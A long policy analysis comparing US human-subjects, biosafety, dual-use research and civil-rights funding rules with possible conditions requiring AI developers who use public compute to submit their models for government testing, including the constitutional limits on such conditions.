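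These institutions kept the review system and reduced the work for low-risk studies. Stanford's research compliance director said this let staff concentrate on riskier ones. But USC had not measured how much time the change saved, and IRB Advisor's report has no figures for injuries or complaints before and after it, so it is unknown whether participants were as safe as before.

USC's policy also depended on knowing who was paying for each study. A researcher who won federal funding partway through had to tell the university immediately, because the full Common Rule then applied. Rose said nobody had broken this requirement. A testing condition with any-training scope would similarly have to require developers to report when they bring a privately trained model to a public machine. The testers would also need access to a model whose early training they had not seen.

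In 2011 USC started the Flexibility Coalition, a group of institutions that shared ways of handling research outside the federal promise. It had more than 50 members by 2013. The historian Zachary Schrag, a critic of IRBs, explained in an interview, *The Big Chill*, that such alternatives were open only to institutions that had not checked the box. He was thinking particularly of social scientists, who often have to follow procedures designed for medicine.

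### Enforcement and the Johns Hopkins suspension

An institution that checked the box risked federal enforcement over research that received no federal money. In *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance* (2024), Kelly, a compliance analyst at OHRP, wrote that institutions were often surprised to learn that OHRP had authority over studies HHS did not support. This confusion, Kelly added, could lead them to miss reports they owed the office. A university could therefore break its promise in a study it could have run under its own rules if it had left the box unchecked.

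The risk could be serious, as OHRP had shown at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. That spring Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, inhaled the drug hexamethonium in a federally funded study of how the airways work. She fell ill and died in June. OHRP investigated and criticised the university's IRB for its review of the study, including its failure to obtain published evidence that the drug could damage the lungs. OHRP also found that the board had not discussed most new studies individually at its meetings.

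In July OHRP suspended nearly all federally supported human-subjects research at the university's medical institutions. The order affected more than 2,000 studies, most of them unrelated to hexamethonium. Treatment could continue where stopping it would have harmed participants. Within days, Johns Hopkins submitted a plan to correct the problems, and OHRP let research resume in stages.

The suspension reached so far because every one of these studies depended on the institution's assurance, so OHRP did not need to find a fault in each study before stopping it. OHRP also had a practical reason to look beyond the asthma research, since the same review system had approved the other studies. The sanction was institution-wide in that it covered all the federally supported projects, but it did not make the Common Rule binding on privately funded ones.

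A government could include a similar sanction in a testing condition that applies to individual models. If a company with five awards of public compute refused to submit one model for testing, the government could suspend all five awards until the company complied. The company's other models would still be exempt from testing. Like suspension from Isambard-AI, the threat would work only on a recipient that still needed public compute.

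Supporters of unchecking the box said it need not weaken protection, because an institution could still require the Common Rule in every study as internal policy. Kelly describes this as a possible alternative to checking the box, under which the institution oversees its other research itself and OHRP gains no authority to investigate it.

That deals with the institution's legal risk but removes the outside check. If a university breaks its own policy in a privately funded study, OHRP cannot step in, although a state regulator or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might be able to. Losing federal oversight matters little for a questionnaire about study habits, but the case for letting an outside body enforce the promise is much stronger for a trial that could injure people.

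### From a compulsory extension to no extension

In July 2011, while many institutions were unchecking the box, HHS asked for comments on a much wider requirement. In an advance notice, an early stage of rulemaking, it considered making any US institution with some Common Rule funding for human-subjects research apply the Common Rule to all its human-subjects research. A single federal grant could then have brought every nonexempt study at a university under the rule, which would have been the equivalent of developer-level scope.

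In September 2015, HHS and the other agencies published a narrower proposal. It would have extended the Common Rule to clinical trials without federal funding at institutions that received federal support for other nonexempt human-subjects research. It excluded trials that the FDA already regulated. The proposal still applied across the whole institution, but only to a kind of research that can do serious harm. An AI version would cover all of a recipient's models above some level of capability, but no others.

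The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, objected that the extension would bring unfunded trials under the regulations only at "the subset of organizations which receive federal grants" (COGR, 2015). Two institutions could run the same trial, with the same risk to participants, and only the one with a federal grant for something else would have to follow the Common Rule.

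Any duty that depends on funding has this problem to some extent. The usual reply is that the government may as well use its leverage over the institutions it funds to protect more people. That is a reasonable argument for acting where there is no general law, but does not explain why participants at an institution without grants deserve less protection. The same objection would apply to a developer-level testing condition. A company that accepted a small amount of public compute would have to submit all its models for testing, while a competitor with more dangerous models could avoid testing by declining the offer.

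The final rule of January 2017 dropped the extension to clinical trials and removed the requirement to state principles for all research. In the preamble, officials announced that OHRP also planned to remove the box on the FWA form that institutions could tick to extend the regulations voluntarily to all their research. Officials had initially considered making that extension compulsory.

OHRP changed the form nine years later. It said it had waited partly to give institutions time to work with their state legislatures on the effects. Two people commented on the new form during a comment period that ended in January 2025. Both raised the consequences for state law, and one mentioned Virginia. OHRP replied that some institutions might be affected but that its action did not change any state's law.

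A Federal Register notice in June 2025 listed removing the box among the planned changes, and OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) gave the public until 14 July to respond. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) told institutions that the office's filing system would close on 12 March for the update. A later HHS newsletter announced that the new form was live.

OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, approved for use until the end of February 2029, applies only to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. It has no box for other research and no statement of principles. Institutions can still follow the Common Rule in all their studies, but they can no longer use the form to place their other research under OHRP's oversight.

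Other bodies may take on some of OHRP's work. In late 2025 AAHRPP told its members that the research community would help fill gaps left by funding cuts at OHRP. An accreditor can withdraw its approval from an institution that performs badly, but it cannot suspend federally funded research the way OHRP did at Johns Hopkins.

### What carries over to an AI company

The FWA shows that a single promise can cover a large and changing set of projects with little effort. An AI developer could sign one agreement and then add each new model as it became relevant. But the FWA contains no list of studies, and OHRP often learns about a particular study only when something goes wrong. Government testers can't examine a model before its release unless the developer tells them it exists, so an assurance for AI would need a register of models or a requirement that developers report new ones.

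Different levels of review would also work well for AI models. In AAHRPP's figures, the median academic organisation had 1,721 active studies, and its full board had reviewed about 225 of them. Many of the others went through a faster process or were exempt. Sorting models in the same way would keep a developer-wide assurance manageable. As with the two versions of the old box, a recipient could also accept basic duties for all its models and stricter ones only for those it trained on public compute.

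Universities' willingness to extend the Common Rule is limited evidence of how companies would behave. A university that extended the rule mostly sent more studies to an IRB that it ran or had chosen. Federal officials became involved if there was an incident or an investigation. A developer-level testing condition would give a government body access to every covered model, perhaps before release and with the safeguards removed. That is a far bigger concession for a company whose unreleased models are among its most valuable secrets.

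A company might well use the same internal tests for all its models, including those built without public compute, because maintaining two sets would be a nuisance. That convenience would give it no reason to invite outside testers to examine the private models. Institutions got no reward for checking the box on the FWA form, but a government that wants this access will probably have to require it or offer something in exchange, such as a larger allocation of computing time.

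Universities also depended on federal funding more than many AI companies do. According to AAUP's *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013), the federal government spent more than $16.5 billion in 2010 on human-subjects research at universities, hospitals and other outside institutions. A university that lost its assurance would lose its share of that money. Public compute programmes have far less leverage over the largest developers, which can buy their own chips. These developers are more like a drug company deciding whether to accept a small research grant.

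The people at risk in a clinical trial are mainly its participants, so a rule that covers the trial covers most of the danger the government has helped to create. Funding the trial does not make an unfunded study at the same institution riskier. An AI developer, however, can use a funded model's weights or outputs to build later models, and public compute can free its private chips for a more dangerous project. Limiting the duty to the funded project therefore leaves a larger gap in AI than in human-subjects research.

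Institutions could check a box promising to apply the federal rules to all their research, but they could withdraw the promise whenever it became inconvenient. Many did, and OHRP eventually stopped accepting it. This history is discouraging for a government that wants wide coverage. A lasting developer-level duty would have to be a binding term of the award. The US biosafety rules use such a term to make some recipients of federal money apply safety requirements to their privately funded research as well.

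## Biosafety rules that cover a whole institution

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, attaches safety rules for genetic engineering to its grants. Once an institution takes NIH money for genetic engineering research, the rules apply to all such research there, including projects that a company or charity pays for. They do not apply to the institution's other research.

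The US government also has policies on dual-use research, meaning research that could be misused to cause harm. It has rewritten them several times since 2012, and the versions differ in how far they cover work it did not fund.

### The NIH Guidelines

Institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering must follow the agency's biosafety rules, even though NIH calls them guidelines. The rules cover DNA and RNA that scientists have joined from separate pieces or made artificially (recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids), and any cells, viruses or organisms that contain such material.

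Under Section I-C of the current text (NIH, 2024), the rules cover research "conducted at or sponsored by" any institution, public or private, that "receives any support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research from NIH". If a university has 20 genetic-engineering projects and NIH pays for one, all 20 must follow the Guidelines. If NIH paid only for the university's patient surveys, Section I-C would not cover any of the 20, though Florida Atlantic University's *Federal Regulations* page notes that other funders or local laws may require the same standards. Because the rules cover sponsored research, a university also cannot avoid them by paying an outside laboratory to do the experiments.

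The Guidelines are narrower abroad, where they mainly cover research that NIH funds. They also cover a trial in people of genetic material developed with NIH money, if the institution that developed the material sponsors or joins the trial. Merely supplying the material does not count as joining. An AI condition could extend to later work in the same limited way, applying when a recipient helps a partner build on a model trained on public compute, but not when a stranger downloads the weights.

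NIH has long insisted on this wide coverage. NIH (2002) reminded researchers that "even privately funded projects" had to comply if the organisation had any NIH support for such research. Neither Section I-C nor the compliance section explains why. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a proposal to replace the Guidelines, comes closest by presenting biosafety as part of NIH's responsibility as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. The wide coverage also makes practical sense, because a modified virus is just as dangerous if a company paid for the experiment, and funded and unfunded projects may share rooms, equipment and staff.

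The amount of review depends on the experiment. Each institution has an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC), which must approve many experiments before they start. A few also need approval from NIH. For others, researchers only have to notify the committee when they begin, and some experiments are exempt. The Guidelines can therefore cover hundreds of projects without sending most of them to a federal official.

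If a privately funded project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its own funding for genetic-engineering research at the institution. It can also require the institution to get its advance approval for any or all genetic-engineering projects, including the private ones. The funding penalty applies only to genetic-engineering research, so a breach in a virus laboratory does not put the university's NIH grants for patient surveys at risk under this provision. An AI funder could similarly require a company that hid a model from testers to get approval before training its next one, if the company wanted to keep its public compute.

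NIH's 2026 proposal would extend the rules to laboratory research with biohazards in general, such as unmodified germs that cause human disease, and would apply them at any institution that receives "any NIH funding". The university's NIH-funded patient surveys would then be enough to bring its privately funded virus research under the rules. The proposal would also relax some requirements by letting a single committee member approve some low-risk work and by no longer covering genetically modified plants. Institutions would file a written assurance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years, according to a comparison of the two sets of rules by NIH (2026). NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026.

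### Dual-use research: the 2014 and 2024 policies

The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) applied to US institutions that received federal money for life-science research of any kind and worked with at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax. ASPR's *Institutional DURC Oversight FAQs* (2014), from the preparedness office of the US health department, confirmed that all work with those agents at such an institution had to comply, whoever paid for it. So a federal grant for plant genetics could bring a privately funded Ebola study under the policy.

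A researcher using a listed agent had to notify the institution's review committee. The committee checked whether the work might have any of seven effects, such as helping the agent spread or resist treatment, and then whether it met the definition of dual-use research of concern. If it did, the institution had 90 days to send the government a draft plan for reducing the risk. The work was not supposed to go ahead until the government had approved a plan. When no federal agency was paying for the research, NIH chose one to handle the case.

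Under this policy, federal officials could decide whether the safety plan for a privately funded experiment was good enough. That is closer to a developer-level testing condition than anything in the human-subjects rules, where wider coverage depended on an institution checking an optional box or adopting its own policy. But the officials reviewed only a written plan, whereas AI testers would need access to the model itself.

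In 2013 the government consulted on whether to cover more than the 15 agents. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), from the White House science office, reports 18 comments on the question, of which eleven favored the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favored a wider one. In eight of the comments, commenters warned that a wider scope would harm research. However, one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA research and high-containment laboratory work reported no additional burden. The government kept the list at 15 agents because this kind of review would be new to many institutions.

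The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) covered more agents and added a second category for pathogens that experiments might make more likely to cause a pandemic. But it was weaker on privately funded work. Under Section 5.4, agencies were to require oversight of this work only where they had legal authority to make that oversight a condition of federal funding. Institutions would then attest that they were reviewing the work and report the number of studies each year. NIH decided to apply the policy to research it funded. COGR told its member universities that NIH "strongly encourages" wider use but does not require it.

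### The May 2025 order and the policy that followed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for a replacement within 120 days. The order was mainly about dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a germ or toxin more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Section 7 told agencies to put four terms in every life-science grant and contract:

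- The recipient agrees that its compliance with the order is "material" to the government's decisions to pay it. This refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for several times its losses when someone obtains money through a false statement.
- The recipient certifies that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" certain research that breaks the order and its policies.
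- The government may treat a violation by any grant recipient as a violation by that person's employer or institution.
- A recipient, employer or institution that commits a violation may immediately lose its current federal funding, and may be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The certification covers what the recipient does with any money, including its own. It refers to "any dangerous gain-of-function research or other life-science research in foreign countries", and "in foreign countries" could apply to both kinds of research or only to the second. If it applies only to the second, the certification would also cover privately funded gain-of-function work in a university's domestic laboratories.

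The attribution term gives the institution a reason to watch all its researchers, because colleagues in other departments could lose their grants over one professor's violation. A testing condition could use the same rule when the applicant for public compute is a research team rather than the company that employs it.

Suspension from Isambard-AI would no longer matter to a developer that had finished training, but liability for false statements would. A five-year ban would also matter if the developer expected to apply again.

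The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, treats privately funded work in three different ways:

1. Any institution with federal money for life-science research must evaluate all its life-science research, whoever funds it, to see whether it is or might become dangerous gain-of-function research.
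2. The institution must report the dangerous or potentially dangerous projects without federal funding once a year to its main federal funder in the life sciences.
3. The ban itself applies only to federal money. For other projects, the policy "strongly encouraged" institutions to develop procedures for preventing dangerous work, but did not require them to.

A university could therefore use a private donor's money to continue a dangerous experiment without breaking the policy's funding ban, as long as it reported the work. According to a footnote, the ban covers only funding because stopping all such research in the US would need a new statute. For AI, a similar condition would give testers a register of the developer's private models, but no right to examine them.

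The table compares how the rules treat work without federal funding. NIH's 2026 proposal is still a draft in this comparison.

| Rules | Federal funding that triggers them | Other work they cover | What the institution must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH money for genetic engineering | All its genetic engineering | Follow the same safety rules |
| 2014 policy | Money for any life-science research | Work with 15 listed agents | Review it and get federal approval of plans for the riskiest work |
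| 2024 policy | Money from an agency with authority to extend the rules | Two categories of risky research | Review it and report the number of studies |
| July 2026 policy | Money for any life-science research | All its life-science research | Look for dangerous projects and report them each year |
| NIH's 2026 draft | Any NIH money | Laboratory work with biohazards | Follow the same safety rules |

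### A danger threshold for AI models

The NIH Guidelines and the 2014 policy each apply across a whole institution, but only to one hazardous class of work. The AI equivalent would cover all of a recipient's models above a danger threshold, wherever it trained them. A company would have to submit a powerful coding agent built in its own data centre for testing, but not its spam filter or a small translation model.

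The threshold could be a list, like the 15 agents. A developer knows roughly how many training operations a model received, just as a laboratory knows whether it has Ebola virus. But the number of operations is a worse guide to danger than the name of a virus, because distillation can produce a capable model with fewer operations.

The alternative is to define the class by what the work could produce. In the 2013 consultation, one commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and relying on the seven effects alone. The July 2026 policy does much the same, and describes itself as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". An AI version might apply to any model that could break into a well-defended network or give a novice substantial help in making a weapon. This fits the danger better, but often nobody knows whether a model has such abilities until someone has tested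 it.

The biosafety policies handle this by screening in stages, and an AI condition could do the same. Under the July 2026 policy, researchers first decide whether their own project might qualify, based on whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". For projects seeking federal money, an independent federal body reviews those that might qualify and may audit up to 25% of those the researchers ruled out. An AI developer could screen all its models, certify which ones fall below the threshold and submit the rest to government testers, who would also check a sample of the models it had left out. The AI condition would need to set a minimum number of these checks, because "up to 25%" could mean none.

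The rule's reach also depends on which uses of public compute trigger the duty. The NIH Guidelines cover an institution's other genetic engineering only if it receives NIH money for genetic engineering. On that approach, a company would have to submit its dangerous models only if it had used public compute to work on a dangerous model. This partly answers the complaint that a small award would impose a large duty. But a company could then avoid submitting its dangerous models by using public compute only for harmless ones. The 2014 policy would not have allowed this, because any federal money for life sciences triggered its requirements.

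### Compliance and its limits

There is little direct evidence of how well institutions follow these rules in privately funded projects. North Dakota State University's *Maintaining compliance with NIH Guidelines*, for example, warns researchers that a breach in any study could cost the university its NIH funding for all research of this kind. This suggests that administrators take the threat of losing funding for other projects seriously, but it doesn't show whether laboratories follow the rules.

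Both the 2014 and 2026 policies rely on the scientist running a project to make the first judgement about its risk, and that scientist may have a strong interest in finding that it is low. OSTP reported that six of the ten comments on compliance in the 2013 consultation complained of limited information about how compliance would work or how the government would enforce it. NIH now proposes that institutions post all their incident reports online, which would make them easier to compare. An AI condition might similarly include publishing how many models each recipient had screened and submitted, without identifying the models.

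The clearest gap is private laboratories that take no federal money. The 2014, 2024 and 2026 policies all encourage these laboratories to adopt similar oversight but do not require it. The 2026 policy warns that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility" for federal funding and contracts, but this gives no incentive to a company that never plans to apply for them.

The select agent regulations apply regardless of funding. They control who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins, including all 15 on the 2014 list. But the US has no overarching biosafety law, and privately funded research is otherwise largely outside federal oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. A private laboratory could therefore need government permission to keep a virus but not need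 any of the reviews a university would need before making it more transmissible.

The May 2025 order told officials to draw up a strategy for research that receives no federal money and to propose legislation where they lacked authority. The same problem affects the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which is meant to catch people trying to buy the ingredients of a dangerous germ. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that Congress should extend the screening system beyond federally funded science.

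### Could wide duties drive work elsewhere?

Critics often object that institution-wide duties push risky work into places with no oversight. If a university must review a company's virus project because of an unrelated federal grant, the company may take the project to a private laboratory instead. The incentive is real, but nobody seems to have shown that this has happened on any scale. Such moves would be hard to count because a laboratory without federal funding does not have to report its projects under these policies.

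The 2013 consultation only weakly supports the objection. The eight comments that predicted harm to research were made before the policy took effect, and the institution that already ran a wider review had found it manageable. One institution's experience is not conclusive either, especially because it had chosen to run the wider review.

The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the July 2026 policy will deter scientists from infectious-disease research in general, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the controversy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter control, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. The report also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. These complaints concern vague definitions and a funding ban more than coverage of private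 work. They suggest that an AI threshold with unclear wording could discourage safe projects as well as dangerous ones.

A narrow rule also gives people a reason to move work outside its scope, and often makes this easier. If a duty covers only federally funded projects, a researcher can avoid it by funding the risky experiment from another source and doing it in the same laboratory. The July 2026 funding ban has this weakness. An institution-wide duty applies whatever the source of funding, so the researcher would have to leave the institution or find another one to do the work. For research that needs a high-containment laboratory, this could be expensive and slow.

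Large AI developers can leave more easily, since they can turn down public compute and keep training in their own data centres with the same staff. A start-up without enough chips is more likely to accept the condition, but its models are also less likely to exceed the danger threshold.

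## US civil-rights law and the constitutional limits on conditions beyond the funded programme

In 1984 the Supreme Court limited Title IX, the 1972 US law against sex discrimination in education, to the part of a college that benefited from federal money. In 1988 Congress extended the law to the whole college but set a narrower rule for most private companies. A testing condition modelled on the rule for companies would leave out much of an AI developer's work.

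The government can often attach conditions that reach beyond the funded work, but the Constitution also bars it from using its money to control what recipients say outside that work. Since 2025, courts have also been deciding whether federal agencies may require grant recipients to certify facts about programmes the government does not fund.

### Grove City College and the student-aid office

Title IX forbids sex discrimination in any education "program or activity" that receives federal financial assistance. Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, took no money directly from the government. The college attributed this to its belief in "institutional self-sufficiency and autonomy", in a legal brief quoted in *The Grove City College Case* (2025), a history in the college's own law journal. But about 140 of its roughly 2,200 students paid their fees with the federal grants now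 called Pell Grants.

Federal officials asked the college for an assurance that it would comply with Title IX. Nobody had accused the college of discriminating, but when it refused to sign, the officials moved to cut off its students' grants. A district court ruled that they could not, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. According to the Supreme Court's later summary, the Third Circuit reasoned that the grants resembled aid with no set purpose, so the whole college was the funded programme.

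The Supreme Court agreed that Grove City College received federal aid through its students. But according to the summary published by U.S. Courts, it held by six votes to three that Title IX applied only to the college's student-aid programme, which benefited from the grants, and not to the whole college.

The college also faced the argument that federal grants free a college's own money for other uses. The Court replied that most federal aid to education has ripple effects of this kind, and that it would be difficult or impossible to tell which programmes had benefited. The same argument arises when public compute frees a company's own chips for another model. The Court treated the difficulty of tracing the benefit as a reason not to extend the duty. A supporter of developer-level scope would draw the opposite conclusion, since a duty that covers the whole recipient makes tracing unnecessary.

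In *Grove City College v. Bell*, Justice Brennan agreed that the college received federal aid but objected to the majority's narrow reading of Title IX. He pointed out that this reading barred the college from discriminating in its financial-aid programme but let it discriminate in admissions, athletics and teaching. Supporters of developer-level testing make the same complaint about testing only one model.

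The college had argued that the condition violated its freedom of association and that of its students. The Court rejected this argument in one paragraph, reasoning that Congress may attach reasonable and unambiguous conditions to aid that colleges are free to refuse. The Aquila Report's *The Grove City College Case* recounts that the college did refuse the aid, leaving the Pell programme immediately after the ruling and the main federal student-loan programme in 1996.

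### The Civil Rights Restoration Act and its rule for companies

On 22 March 1988, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Civil Rights Restoration Act, *Public Law 100-259* (1988). The Act changed the definition of "program or activity" in Title IX and in three similar laws on race, disability and age. The phrase now means all the operations of a body the Act lists, if any part of it receives federal aid. A federal grant to a college's chemistry department therefore brings the college's athletics under Title IX.

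Private companies have a different rule, which is in clause (3) of the U.S. Code's *20 USC 1687*:

- Title IX covers the entire company if the aid goes to the company "as a whole".
- It also covers the entire company if its main business is education, health care, housing, social services, or parks and recreation.
- For any other company, it covers only the "entire plant or other comparable, geographically separate facility" that receives the aid.

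The Senate committee's report on the bill gave the federal rescue of the carmaker Chrysler as an example of aid to a company as a whole. Money for a limited purpose, such as job training, did not count as such aid, even if a company spent it at several plants.

The Act is about discrimination and would not require anyone to test an AI model. But someone drafting a testing condition could copy its definitions, which courts and agencies have worked with for almost four decades. Free computing time would probably qualify as aid, because federal civil-rights regulations define aid to include free or reduced-price use of federal property. A lease of federal land at full market price, like those planned under Executive Order 14141, probably would not qualify.

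The table shows what a testing condition would cover if it used the Act's definitions.

| Recipient | What the condition would cover |
|---|---|
| A university with free time on a federal supercomputer | The whole university |
| A hospital company with free time to train a scan-reading model | The whole company, because its main business is health care |
| An AI developer with free time for one project | Only the facility that receives the aid |
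| The same developer after a federal loan saves it from bankruptcy | The whole company |
| A research company that the developer and the university set up together, with free time for one project | The whole of the joint company |

The third row covers the most common case for a commercial AI developer and is the hardest to apply. Suppose a developer's engineers in a San Francisco office log in to a government supercomputer in Tennessee, while the developer trains its strongest model in its own data centre in Texas. The supercomputer is not the developer's facility, so the aided facility is presumably the office. The condition might cover the strongest model if the engineers who build it also work in that office, but would not if they work in another city.

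The geographical rule for companies makes more sense for discrimination than for AI safety. Workers stay at the aided factory where a manager might mistreat them, but a developer can copy a model to another site in minutes. Applied to AI developers, the rule would therefore share the main weakness of site-level scope.

Using Congress's list for AI would also put the widest duty on the wrong companies. A hospital group would have to submit all its software, while an AI developer might submit only one model. Congress chose businesses that often do the work of a public agency, but a drafter could write a different list for AI. The condition might cover the entire company if its main business is developing general-purpose AI models, and only the aided facility otherwise. A bank that used public compute to train a fraud detector would then have a small duty. But so might Google, which earns most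 of its money from advertising, so the test would need to be based on the models a company develops as well as its sources of income.

### What the Constitution allows

The government does not have to fund anyone, but the Constitution limits the conditions it can attach to funding. Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, it may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Most of the relevant cases concern the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

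In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, rules for federally funded family-planning projects. The rules barred staff from counselling patients about abortion within the project and required the project to be physically and financially separate from any abortion services. A clinic could still provide abortions and campaign for abortion rights outside the funded project. The Court contrasted these limits on the project with a condition on the *recipient* that stops it from exercising its rights even in work it pays for itself.

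On that reasoning, a requirement to test only the model built with public compute is easy to defend, because it governs only the work the public has supported. A requirement to test all of a developer's models is a condition on the recipient, but this alone does not make it unconstitutional. A company would still have to show that testing its other models burdens a constitutional right.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is the closest match to a developer-level duty to give access. The Solomon Amendment, a federal law, required universities to let military recruiters onto campus on the same terms as other employers. If one part of a university refused, the whole university could lose certain federal funds. A group of law schools objected because they did not want to help the armed forces recruit while the forces excluded openly gay people.

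All eight justices who took part rejected the challenge. They reasoned that Congress could have directly required universities to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding. The law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. Sending students an email about a recruiter's visit involved some speech, but only as part of giving access. The schools also remained free to criticise the military's policy.

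Seven years later, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) set a limit on funding conditions. Congress had funded organisations that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each had a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups feared that this would alienate people they were trying to help. By six votes to two, the Court struck the condition down for the American groups that had sued, because it required them to adopt the government's view as their own, in the rest of their work as well as in the funded project.

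The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the funded programme. It admitted that the line is hard to draw, since a government could define almost any programme to include the condition it wants. For example, an agency could describe its scheme as "computing power for companies that accept testing of all their models". A court would consider how the condition affects the company's rights rather than rely on this description.

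In 2020 the same American groups asked the Court to extend their exemption to the legally separate organisations they worked through in other countries. The Court refused by five votes to three, holding that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. It considered the rights of each separately incorporated body separately. So if a testing condition covers a developer's foreign affiliates, those operating abroad could not object on free-speech grounds, though the American parent could still object to terms that restrict its own speech.

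### Whether testing regulates speech or conduct

The case for treating a safety test as conduct relies mainly on *FAIR*. The company gives government testers a working copy of a model or a connection to it, and the testers run the tests. The company does not have to agree with their methods or repeat their findings. If testers have a model try to break into a simulated network, they are measuring what a product can do, much as an inspector tests a car's brakes.

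Companies could reply that a language model is expression, because developers decide what it should discuss, refuse and recommend, and its answers are words that people read. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, because people cannot read billions of numbers and learn what the author thinks. The status of a model's answers is also unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's answers were speech.

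A duty to let someone examine a model does not forbid any of the model's answers, even if those answers are speech. The conduct argument is therefore stronger for a condition that requires only access. That could change if the government used the results to control what the model tells the public. If testers could end a company's award because its chatbot criticised the government's economic policy, the company would have a strong First Amendment claim, even if the condition called this a test of "behaviour".

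Reports raise a different problem, because the company has to write them. A register of models, with dates and training operations, requires only facts, which courts often allow the government to demand for a good reason. A company would have a stronger objection if it had to publish a statement that its model poses a serious danger when it believed otherwise. Requiring a company to promise support for the government's views on AI risk would be very close to requiring funded groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, which the Court rejected in 2013.

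The facts of *FAIR* also differ from AI testing in ways that help companies. The Court gave Congress particular deference because the law concerned military recruitment. A campus recruiter also does not learn the university's most valuable secrets. Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, like military recruitment, have a strong link to national security, but tests of whether a model gives accurate medical advice have a weaker one, so a court might examine them more closely.

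Trade secrets could give companies a separate claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company complained that a federal agency had used and disclosed its safety data. The Court held that this could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data, but not if the company had submitted the data to get permission to sell its products, knowing how the agency might use it. A testing condition should therefore specify who may see the weights, what they may do with them and when they must delete them.

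### The certification cases of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to include two terms in every grant and contract, as part of a campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The recipient had to certify that it did not operate "any programs promoting DEI" that violated federal anti-discrimination law. It also had to agree that its compliance with that law was "material" to the government's decision to pay. The biosafety order of May 2025 used much the same terms.

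The word "any" extends the certification to work the grant doesn't fund. A charity with a federal grant for job training would also have to certify its privately funded mentoring scheme. Judges have disagreed about whether this is lawful, partly because they were deciding different legal questions.

The Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) blocked the Labor Department from requiring the certification from any of its grantees or contractors. Chicago Women in Trades, a non-profit that helps women enter skilled trades, brought the case. The judge thought it would probably win its free-speech claim. Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades* reports his reasoning that people may advocate breaking the law unless they are inciting others to do so. A ban on "promoting" illegal DEI could therefore restrict lawful speech.

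In another case, the Supreme Court then cautioned judges against orders that protect people who have not sued, but the Illinois judge kept his order in October 2025. The order still applies only to the Labor Department, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes in *Illinois Federal Court Upholds Nationwide Injunction*. The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal on 30 January 2026, according to Crepeau (2026) in *DOJ Pressed on 'Illegal' DEI Initiatives at Seventh Circuit*.

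A week after that hearing, the Fourth Circuit reached a different result in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* (2026). The certification covered programmes without federal money, which the judges wrote "gives us some pause, but not enough". They reasoned that recipients were only certifying that they obeyed existing law, and that nobody has a free-speech right to run a programme that breaks it. If officials later misread the law, a recipient could challenge them over the particular programme.

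The Fourth Circuit's decision gives only limited support to developer-level testing. The plaintiffs challenged the order on its face, so they had to show it was unconstitutional in a substantial share of cases, not just their own. The certification also repeated duties that recipients already had, whereas a duty to submit every model to government testers would usually be new. The court repeated the 2013 warning about using funds to control speech outside the funded programme, in a footnote about a separate provision of the president's orders that ended DEI grants.

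In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland also declined to block a newer order on contractors' DEI activities. The challengers had not shown that it probably violated free speech, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

### When an agency writes the condition

The most useful ruling for someone drafting a testing condition is the Ninth Circuit's *County of King v. Turner*, decided on 25 August 2026. The court covers California, where several of the largest AI developers are based. It asked whether Congress had given the agencies power to impose grant conditions, and did not decide whether the conditions violated the Constitution's protection of speech.

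The federal housing and transport departments added several conditions to grants they had already awarded, at least conditionally, to 31 cities, counties and local agencies. One condition required recipients to certify that they did not operate "any programs" that broke anti-discrimination law. The departments relied on Title VI, the 1964 law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Title VI lets an agency enforce the ban "with respect to" the programme it funds. The court held that the certification was probably unlawful where it covered programmes without federal aid, but the departments could still require it for funded ones. Judge Bumatay, who dissented on most of the other conditions, agreed with narrowing the lower court's order in this way.

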